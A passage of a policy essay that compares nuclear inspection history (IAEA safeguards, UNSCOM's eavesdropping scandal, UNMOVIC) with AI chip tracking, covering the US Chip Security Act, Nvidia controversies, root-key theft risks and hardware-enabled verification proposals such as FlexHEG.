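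The IAEA spent the next eight years reconstructing what Iraq had done. A panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reported to the Security Council that the programme was very well funded and covered every stage from obtaining uranium to designing a weapon (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999*). Iraq was aiming for a small arsenal, but the IAEA found no indication that it had succeeded.

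### The Additional Protocol

The discovery "severely shook public confidence" in IAEA safeguards, according to *Lessons from post-war Iraq for the international full-scope safeguards regime*, an article in Arms Control Today. Another surprise followed in 1993, when South Africa announced that it had built nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, puts the number at seven devices, which South Africa had secretly dismantled by 1991. Governments responded by giving the inspectors more power, though they might reasonably have decided that safeguards were not worth having.

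In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme called 93+2, so named because it was meant to produce proposals within two years. The first part relied on powers the agency already had. The second part required new legal authority and became the Additional Protocol, which a state signs on top of its existing safeguards agreement. In PNNL's *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, one of those involved recalled that after Iraq, a set of proposals made sense only if it could give a high level of assurance that states were not doing undeclared work at places the agency already knew about.

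In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model text that requires a state to describe every building on a nuclear site and report related work that involves no nuclear material, such as enrichment research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to see any place on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also visit some other locations and take surface samples, because enrichment and reprocessing leave microscopic traces that are very hard to clean up.

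An article in the IAEA's bulletin argued that, if inspectors had held these powers earlier, Iraq could not have carried out most of its secret activities in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This seems right for Tuwaitha, where inspectors were already on site, but less certain for the enrichment plants Iraq was building elsewhere, because somebody would first have had to tell the agency where to look. The article argued that published sources and information from other governments would have revealed more of Iraq's intentions, but that depends on governments choosing to share what they know.

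Joining the Protocol is voluntary, and uptake has taken decades. It came into force for the United States in 2009 and for Iraq in 2012. By June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had the Protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, reported that Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026. That should bring the total to 146.

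Some of the most important states have no Additional Protocol in force. Iran signed one in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the terms provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). In November 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reported that a proposed agreement would allow inspections in Saudi Arabia with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, the same gap as at Tuwaitha more than thirty years earlier.

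Where the Protocol applies, the IAEA no longer relies on a state's accounts alone. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Its analysts also work out how each state could obtain material for a weapon and how long each route would take, then concentrate inspections on the quickest and most sensitive routes. A chip regulator could rank the routes to a large hidden computing cluster in the same way, including theft of a key.

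### Twelve years without a budget increase

Governments approved these reforms much sooner than they paid for them. In the mid-1980s the UN's largest contributors imposed a policy of "zero real growth", which let budgets rise only with inflation. The policy essentially froze the IAEA's budget until 2003, according to IPS, a news agency. The agency therefore had to design 93+2, negotiate the Protocol and begin using it without a real increase in its regular budget.

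*Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a 1998 report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, criticised the IAEA for having no long-term plan setting out what the new measures would cost. The IAEA assumed that the measures would pay for themselves by reducing the need for routine inspections. If they didn't, the auditors expected the agency to ask the United States for money on top of the heavy support it already received.

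In July 2003, governments finally agreed to what the IAEA called its first significant budget increase in more than a decade and a half. Spending on verification would rise from $89.3 million in 2003 to $108.7 million in 2007, or 21.7% after inflation, according to the IAEA's *Report to the Board of Governors by the Co-Chairmen* (2003). Verification received about three-quarters of the agency's increase. The IAEA's staff had requested $108.5 million for 2004, so verification spending would reach roughly the requested amount three years late.

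Voluntary contributions had covered part of the gap. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, said in the agency's *Statement to the Board of Governors* that relying on these contributions had harmed its independence, planning and staffing. A verification body that needs extra money from one powerful member is poorly placed to refuse that member's other requests, as UNSCOM's experience also suggests.

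The failure in Iraq probably wasn't the main reason for the increase in the safeguards budget. By July 2003 North Korea had halted the IAEA's verification work there, and inspectors were pressing Iran to explain its own nuclear activities. The increase also didn't permanently change how governments fund the agency, since the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* kept to zero real growth. Four generations of AI chips, at about three years each, could pass in the time governments took to increase the safeguards budget after Iraq.

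### How US intelligence used UNSCOM

In 1991 the Security Council also created the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme. UN sanctions, including an oil embargo, were to remain until Iraq complied. National governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid their salaries.

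By 1999, according to Amorim, UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles Iraq had imported and dealt with more than 88,000 chemical munitions. It also uncovered a biological weapons programme whose full extent Iraq had concealed until 1995. But Iraq kept obstructing the inspectors, and UNSCOM turned to intelligence methods to find out what Iraq was hiding.

In 1995 Scott Ritter, an American inspector, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners that his colleagues could carry around Iraq. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, approved the plan in 1996. The scanners picked up coded messages between Iraqi security units, including warnings that inspectors were on their way. UNSCOM could not decode the recordings, so it had them carried by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The Washington Post published these details on 8 January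 1999, and Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduced the article.

The same Iraqi units hid the weapons and protected Saddam Hussein, so recordings that helped UNSCOM understand the concealment could also help a government that wanted to overthrow him. Ekeus told members of the Security Council about this problem in early 1997. In a memo quoted in *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999), he had already complained to the director of the CIA that UNSCOM had carried out three collection missions and received none of the data.

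In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It replaced the portable scanners with automatic monitors, which sent the intercepted messages by satellite to the NSA. Washington let only two people at UNSCOM see the results: Richard Butler, Ekeus's Australian successor, and Butler's American deputy. The NSA supplied partial transcripts, whereas Israel had supplied complete ones. American officials insisted that they passed on everything relevant, but UNSCOM could not check this independently. Its officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and look at the raw material.

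UNSCOM had at least agreed to the radio operation. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 2 March 1999) described another operation that UNSCOM had not agreed to. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 Iraqi sites with video cameras. Inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when UNSCOM, with Iraq's consent, began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's anonymous sources, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These were ordinary military communications that had little to do with banned weapons.

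The officials behind the operation knew it risked discrediting an international arms control system, but they judged discovery unlikely and the stakes in Iraq high enough to justify the risk. They seem to have been too confident that it would stay secret. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and guessed that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters there. Britain intercepted the agent's message and asked the NSA for an explanation in May 1997, but the NSA did not give one.

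### The denials and the end of inspections

Officials retreated from their denials in stages. On 6 January 1999, the day the first story appeared, the United Nations said in *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) that Kofi Annan had "only rumours" and that Butler had categorically denied the allegations. Annan's advisers had been telling Gellman that Annan was convinced of them, and some acknowledged that he wanted to pressure Butler to resign. Within two days American officials confirmed the radio operation. Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that the officials presented the intelligence they kept as a by-product of legitimate inspections.

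The US government never confirmed the camera story, but its spokesmen stopped categorically denying it. Ekeus did not believe the story. He pointed out that the relay stations stood in the open under Iraqi control, and said that Iraqi counterintelligence agents were "dismantling these stations all the time" and would have noticed anything odd. His doubts are worth taking seriously because he knew the system well, but he also had a reputation to protect.

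The inspectors had already left Iraq when the spying scandal broke, so it did not drive them out. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their remaining staff in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. The first detailed accounts of the eavesdropping came out about three weeks after the bombing began.

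For years Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying, which gave it a convenient reason to refuse access. The disclosures showed the accusation was at least partly true. Some of the January reports suggested that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped Washington choose targets for the December bombing. If so, Iraq's leaders had made themselves easier to attack by admitting inspectors, and other governments would have good reason to remember that when asked to admit inspectors themselves. American officials maintained the intelligence had been of little value against the Iraqi government.

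The Security Council was already divided. The United States and Britain wanted Iraq fully disarmed before the UN lifted sanctions, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift them and rely on monitoring. After the bombing, Iraq refused to discuss the monitors' return until sanctions ended. Diplomats quoted in IPS's *No Signs of Thaw on Iraq* (1999) expected that further spying accusations from Ritter would do little to end the standoff. The scandal mostly helped governments that already wanted UNSCOM gone. Butler announced in February that he would leave in June, and Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition.

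### How UNMOVIC tried to prevent a repeat

In March 1999 Amorim's panel recommended monitoring that would be, "if anything, more intrusive" than before, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Since 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, the panel was unlikely to recommend giving up inspections. But it also wanted inspectors employed directly by the UN, independent funding, and a rule against using the monitoring system for purposes outside the Security Council's resolutions.

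The Council adopted much of this in December 1999, when it replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the later war, concluded that the decision reflected the allegations of spying and bias. Ekeus told the inquiry that the Council had dissolved perhaps the most successful inspection system in the history of disarmament. According to the inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, he said the British foreign secretary, Robin Cook, had forced the change through despite American hesitation. Britain, though a close ally of the United States, apparently thought UNSCOM could not be saved.

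Most of UNMOVIC's staff were UN employees, who could not take instructions from any government. Its organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) allowed experts paid by their own governments only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. UNMOVIC did not have to tell governments when it hired their citizens, according to a British minister (Hansard, 2002). The UN funded UNMOVIC with a small share of the money from Iraq's supervised oil exports (UNMOVIC, 2003), so Iraq in effect paid for its own inspection. These arrangements made UNMOVIC less dependent on other governments for staff and money.

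Governments could give intelligence only to UNMOVIC's chairman or to a single office, whose head could share it with people the chairman had approved. UNMOVIC could not give intelligence to governments, although its staff could ask questions and describe what would be useful. UNMOVIC kept its own findings in a database that employees could consult only as far as their work required.

These arrangements were tested only briefly. Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade, and the war ended its inspections the following March. The UN also lost experience during the long gap, since about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000. UNMOVIC's rules were a sensible response to what had gone wrong, but there is little evidence about whether they would have kept out a determined intelligence agency.

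### Evasion and abuse with a chip key

Iraq did its secret work away from the material inspectors were checking, so it did not need to forge reports about that material. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a cluster of smuggled or home-made chips that never report to anyone. A state that stole the certifying root key could also cheat within the reporting system, by making fake chips appear idle in a declared data centre while the real ones trained a model elsewhere.

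The Additional Protocol is a possible model for limiting that damage, because it lets inspectors look for things a state has not reported. Fake chips take up no space and use no electricity, so inspectors would have a good chance of noticing them by counting machines or comparing the reports with a power meter. Finding real chips that a state had hidden would be harder and would probably depend on trade records, satellite images and other governments' intelligence, as finding undeclared nuclear sites did.

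If Gellman's account is right, the camera relays closely resemble abuse of the firmware-signing root key. Iraq accepted equipment for an agreed purpose, and the country that supplied the technicians secretly added a second purpose. A state that held the key could do the same with a firmware update, if it could get the update onto the chips. It might also be able to shut the chips down, which has no real equivalent in the Iraqi case.

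Ekeus's objection shows that physical possession of a device may offer little assurance. Iraqi agents could take the relays apart but, by Gellman's account, still missed the antennas. Searching an AI chip with billions of transistors for a hidden function would be much harder. UNMOVIC's rules are easier to copy. No single government should be able to sign firmware alone, and the verifier should receive only the figures both sides have agreed to share. The radio operation is also a reason not to let one state process the raw reports and decide what everyone else sees.

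The spying did more political damage to inspection in Iraq than the hidden programme did. Governments expanded the IAEA's powers and eventually its budget after the programme came to light, but they abolished UNSCOM after the eavesdropping was revealed. Part of the reason may be that honest states have a motive to ask for stronger checks after evasion, whereas abuse gives the inspected state a motive to refuse them and gives its allies a respectable argument for supporting it.

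But other differences between the two cases could explain much of this. In 1991 Iraq had just lost a war and could not easily refuse inspectors, and the states that later accepted the Additional Protocol did so voluntarily and over many years. By 1998 sanctions had lasted eight years, three permanent members of the Security Council wanted them lifted, and the United States and Britain were prepared to use force. UNSCOM might well have ended even without the spying. Evasion also had consequences beyond the IAEA's reforms, because Iraq's record of concealment made its later denials hard to believe, including in the months before the 2003 invasion.

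Annan, Butler and Ekeus worried that the spying charges would make later arms control agreements harder to verify. The record of the IAEA's Additional Protocol shows little sign of this. According to the agency's status list, the protocol was in force in only five countries when the camera story broke in March 1999, and well over a hundred have accepted its more intrusive inspections since. But some might have joined sooner without the scandal, and nobody had accused the IAEA's own inspectors of planting the antennas. A state whose data centres ran on chips that a rival could reprogram would have more reason to worry than most countries the IAEA inspects, because its position would be closer to Iraq's.

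## US and Chinese reactions to AI chip scandals, 2025–2026

China's government already suspects that the United States could turn AI chips against their owners. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip the company had designed to fit within American export limits. In Washington, smuggling cases and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped push a bill on chip tracking towards a vote. Both reactions give some idea of what a government does when it stops trusting a chip or the company that sells it, although neither was a response to a stolen root key.

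### The H20 summons

The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence of a back door. It cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking on exported chips, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, from December 2025, also traces the questioning to American calls for location checks, and reports that Nvidia strongly denied having back doors. A proposal in Congress was therefore enough to bring official suspicion on chips Nvidia had sold before any such proposal became law.

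H20 sales then collapsed, though it is unclear how much the alleged back doors contributed. Nvidia told investors that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the US government began to require licences for them. The government relented that summer, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October. Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying the chip, but they had reasons besides the alleged back doors. They wanted Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips, and Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, had said on television that the aim was to get China's developers addicted to American technology.

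Doubts about Chinese demand for the H20 extended to the more powerful H200. When President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow H200 exports, foreign policy experts questioned whether Beijing would let companies buy the chip, according to The Standard.

China objected to the American chip bills on different grounds. In July 2026, after reports that three of them would go into the annual US defence bill, the Chinese embassy's spokesperson, Liu Chang, accused the United States of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. The remarks quoted in Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, were about blocked companies and disrupted supply chains and did not mention back doors. Beijing's complaints seem to conflict, since it wants access to American chips but also suspects them. Proof that a root key had been misused would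 give Beijing the evidence it lacked in 2025. But the H20 case suggests that Beijing can act on suspicion alone when it has other reasons to want an American chip out of its market.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. A week later, eight House members from both parties introduced their own version, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Huang had just told reporters that there was "no evidence" of anyone smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

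The U.S. Senate's original *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Commerce would also have had to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to verify what work a chip was doing and to change how illegally acquired chips functioned. That would have taken the government partway towards compute accounting and offline licensing.

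Congress began to loosen the bill within weeks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up redraft dated 15 July, replaced "180 days" with "one year". The House Foreign Affairs Committee kept the longer deadline in the version it approved in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared that version with the original and found that other deadlines were also longer. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, assumed that lobbying by chip companies was responsible, but the comparison of the texts is sound whether or not that is true.

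In June 2026 Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who sponsored the House bill, proposed adding it to the defence bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), made further concessions. The deadlines below run from enactment unless the table gives another starting point.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
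|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Which checks count | Location verification | Commerce chooses from several, including audits and location signals | Commerce chooses from several, including audits, company declarations and location signals |
| Reports of suspected tampering | Compulsory within 180 days | Compulsory, with rules due within one year | Commerce may make them compulsory |
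| Study of stronger checks | Due within one year | Due within two years | Due within two years |
| Adopting stronger checks | Compulsory within two years of the study, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional | Optional |

Other wording became weaker between March and June. The committee called for checks "to the maximum extent practicable", while Huizenga's amendment called for them only to the extent that they matched recommendations Commerce itself would write. The amendment's list of methods to study also left out workload checks and changes to the function of smuggled chips.

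### What the defence bill would require

On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the final text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long, would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). It has not passed, but on 9 December The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The House had passed an earlier version in July by only 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026), so a smooth passage was likely but not certain.

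Huizenga's June amendment describes how the tracking would work in the most detail, though negotiators may have changed it by December. Commerce would send Congress a report on possible mechanisms within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the first checks would be due around December 2027. Stronger checks might not arrive until late 2030, and chipmakers would probably have released two more generations of chips by then.

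Commerce could choose among several kinds of check, and vary them by region and by company:

- Inspectors could visit the approved data centre periodically and count the chips.
- A company based in the United States, or another that Commerce considers reliable, could declare periodically that it still has all its chips. The amendment calls these declarations attestations, but a company makes them, not a chip.
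- The chip could answer location signals from a trusted server.
- Commerce could accept any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

Only one of the amendment's three methods, the location signal, needs a cryptographic key in the chip. If someone stole the root key behind it, Commerce could switch to audits and company declarations without a new law. The concessions that created this flexibility weakened the bill, but they also make the law less likely to fail if one generation of chips is compromised. The 1994 flaw in Clipper threatened a much narrower policy, which tied police access to one chip and one method.

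The audits are weaker than they could be because, as Rehman points out, "periodic" inspections need not be random, and a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can bring in the missing chips for the day. The smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian case fooled inspectors in much the same way. The amendment would allow but not require Commerce to keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, which would help it recover from a compromise.

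The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require the most intrusive mechanisms, which are kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) and location checks that need new hardware. A location scheme under this law would therefore probably rely on keys that manufacturers already put in their chips for other customers. A thief with those keys could fake a chip's location but could not use the law's checks to shut down anyone's data centre, which should limit the harm to honest owners.

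The provision on tampering does not clearly cover theft of a root key. Commerce could require companies to report when a check fails to confirm a chip's location or when there is evidence of tampering with the chip. Location reports made with a stolen certifying root key would pass the check, and the theft might leave no mark on any chip. A chipmaker that discovered an intruder in its signing system might reasonably conclude that the rule did not require a report. DigiNotar kept quiet for 40 days in a similar position. The final rule could also require companies to report suspected key theft.

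The Commerce Secretary could waive any of the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The secretary would have to find that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. If a root key compromise led foreign buyers to abandon American chips, those findings could be easier to justify. A future administration could then use a waiver to end chip tracking without Congress voting against it.

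### "Potentially infeasible"

The chip industry publicly opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia, AMD and others, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Three months later it still warned that unproven security features could undermine global trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

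Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the act, gave a different account in an interview with MIT Technology Review that November, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that in private technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account, so it deserves some caution.

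But other evidence supports him. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says prototypes already run on H100 chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

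The association and Nvidia's engineers may have been answering different questions. Nvidia can probably build a location check, but nobody has run one on millions of chips whose owners have a reason to cheat. The trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because opponents were also resisting the deployment that would validate it. "Untested" was fair, but "potentially infeasible" looks exaggerated.

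The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that tracking functions could make American chips less secure and put the systems that use them at risk. Nvidia had made a similar argument in August 2025, when it compared chip controls with the Clipper chip. The argument is weaker against a location check that uses a chip's existing key than against a remote shutdown function, which would give someone who stole the key something new to abuse.

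The best independent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It compared tracking methods on how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were, and concluded that location signals, backed by physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, would be the most robust feasible system. The cost would be bearable but "non-trivial". Signals would become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grew. This matters because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has very limited resources, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* pointed out.

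CSET also thought that the shortcomings of location checks had received too little attention. It expected the checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but did not treat them as proof that a chip was in the right place. If governments present the policy in those modest terms, a stolen key would deprive them of a source of leads, but inspectors could keep using information from elsewhere. The same theft would look like the failure of the whole policy if governments had promised that no chip could go missing.

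CSET recommended letting companies try different methods before Commerce settled on any. It wanted one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, and a certified third party to run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. An independent operator would make it harder for a chipmaker to hide its customers' missing chips. The operator would still need its own registry of chip keys in case the chipmaker's root certificate became untrustworthy.

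### How the scandals helped the bill

By the end of 2025 there was plenty of evidence of smuggling. On 8 December the Justice Department announced that it had shut down a ring that had exported at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo. In the same year, despite evidence that export controls were failing, Nvidia successfully lobbied Congress, with White House support, to remove another chip export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence bill.

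In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act the following week. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the indictment had given the bill new urgency. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, cited repeated examples of Chinese "espionage, theft, and diversion" in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Bloomberg Government and The Ripon Advance both described bipartisan support, but Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, while The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gave the result as 42–0.

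By mid-July Senate leaders were planning to add the act to their defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported these plans months before the scandal around Huang, so the scandal did not create the support for these measures.

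The scandal concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. A federal indictment alleges that the company helped divert Nvidia technology to China, which Megaspeed denies. In autumn 2026 it emerged that Huang had not disclosed a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China has denied.

In November, the Commerce Department issued a new rule, which Dille (2026) described in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* as the first policy response to the scandal. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, then approved the three chip bills, which allowed lawmakers to include them in the defence bill. Huang testified to the committee after this, on 3 December, and the hearing increased the pressure.

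At the hearing, Huang said he regretted that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, 19 months after telling reporters there was no evidence of it. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his prepared remarks, he said the company had not knowingly sold advanced chips to anyone who diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

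The senators focused on whether they could trust the company. Scott asked whether such firms could handle sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and investors, and asked why the government had let him put national security at risk. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he declined to appear later that month. If the December text follows Huizenga's amendment, Congress will still leave most of the important decisions about chip tracking to Lutnick's department.

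The scandals made the bill more likely to pass but did not undo the changes that had weakened it. Its first deadline was still twice as long in June 2026 as in May 2025, despite the smuggling cases that had accumulated in between. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would have a more immediate effect because it would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

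### Nvidia's own lost keys

Nvidia has lost control of signing keys before. In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into its network, and the company confirmed that the intruders had taken employees' credentials and proprietary information and had begun to leak it. The leak included two expired certificates, with their private keys, that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers, the software that lets a PC operate its graphics card. Windows still accepted some drivers signed with old certificates, and criminals soon used the leaked ones to disguise malware.

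The keys Lapsus$ leaked from Nvidia were used to sign PC software, and nobody has publicly shown that the group also obtained root keys for AI chips. The leak still shows that a determined group could get into Nvidia's network and find signing keys there. It did little lasting damage to confidence in the company. Customers kept buying its chips, and three years later members of Congress proposed a policy that would depend partly on Nvidia's security.

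Ransomware groups claimed further breaches of Nvidia in November and December 2026. Such groups often exaggerate because they want the victim to pay. A claim to hold a root key would be unusually easy to test, because the group could sign a message someone else chose and anyone could check the signature with Nvidia's public key. Regulators should ask for that proof before suspending a generation of chips, but should start preparing a replacement key while they wait.

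### Whose failure would a stolen key be?

The controls that failed over the past two years were export licences, sales records and occasional inspections, and chip tracking was the proposed remedy. The push for stricter controls that followed doesn't show that a stolen root key would also make Congress more determined, because nobody has yet seen how Congress reacts when chip tracking itself fails.

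The events of 2025 and 2026 also suggest that a company's disgrace can matter more than a policy's failure. Smuggling was well documented when Nvidia had the GAIN AI Act removed in 2025. A year later, Nvidia had lost much of its credibility in Congress, and similar measures were back in the bill. The comparison is imperfect because the Super Micro case happened in between and support for the bills was already growing, but it fits the senators' emphasis on trust.

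If a careless chipmaker lost a root key, Congress would probably treat it much as it has treated Megaspeed, with hearings, penalties and demands for closer supervision. If the compromise instead came through something the government had required, such as a new location service or a server run by a Commerce-approved contractor, the chip industry could say it had warned Congress in March 2026 that the technology was untested. Lawmakers who had voted for tracking would also have a reason to play down the breach, as the NSA did with Clipper.

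The US could tighten export controls without relying on mechanisms in the chips. The December bill combines chip tracking with a ban on sales of the most advanced chips to China, and a Congress that no longer trusted location reports could extend the ban to more countries. Export policy would then become stricter while hardware-enabled mechanisms lost political support. This seems at least as likely as abandoning controls altogether, and observers could easily mistake the stricter policy for a sign that hardware-enabled governance had survived.

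Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with the licence verified before the chip could connect. Huizenga's amendment would leave Commerce with audits even if it lost every location signal. Under Foster's plan, however, a thief with the licence-signing key could authorise smuggled chips, and officials who revoked the key too quickly could leave honest owners without a valid licence. Congress would find it much harder to blame one company for either failure.

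## What a compromise would do to trust between states

If a root key were stolen, Congress could amend a chip law or switch to audits without another country's agreement. But two rival governments that used chips to check each other's AI development would have to agree on a response, and each might suspect the other of the theft. Researchers have worked out several ways for states to run such checks, but governments have not adopted any of them.

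### Proposals for checking an AI agreement

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is probably the most ambitious proposal. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a tamper-proof enclosure would hold an AI chip and a simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could then sign a statement that a developer had trained a model with fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact number. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the signing key and could also destroy the AI chip.

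*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists 25 requirements for the system, including that it has no back doors, that it accepts updates only when enough of the agreed parties approve them, and that nobody can falsify its claims with a stolen key. These requirements are goals, and the last one concerns keys stored in the devices. An enclosure around a chip cannot stop someone from stealing a root key from the organisation that keeps it.

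*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two kinds of treaty that FlexHEG could support. Under a verification agreement, the chips would only produce reports. A state could break the rules or stop reporting at any time, and the others would retaliate, perhaps by dropping the rules too. Under a ruleset agreement, the chips would refuse to run forbidden work, and the rules would change only when all or most of the participating states signed an update. A thief could use a stolen key to produce false reports under either treaty, but under a ruleset agreement the thief might also be able to free its own chips from the rules.

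*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys a wider range of methods for locating AI chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming the results of safety tests. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting each chip's private key the main security problem for remote location checks. Most of the methods need years of research, but they argue that inspectors with enough access could often do the same job.

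*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a paper written partly by researchers at the think tank RAND, suggests combining six verification layers. The first is security features inside the AI chips. Two more would use separate devices, one to tap the data passing between chips and the other to take physical measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer could in principle verify a whole agreement by itself, so the parties could still check compliance if one failed.

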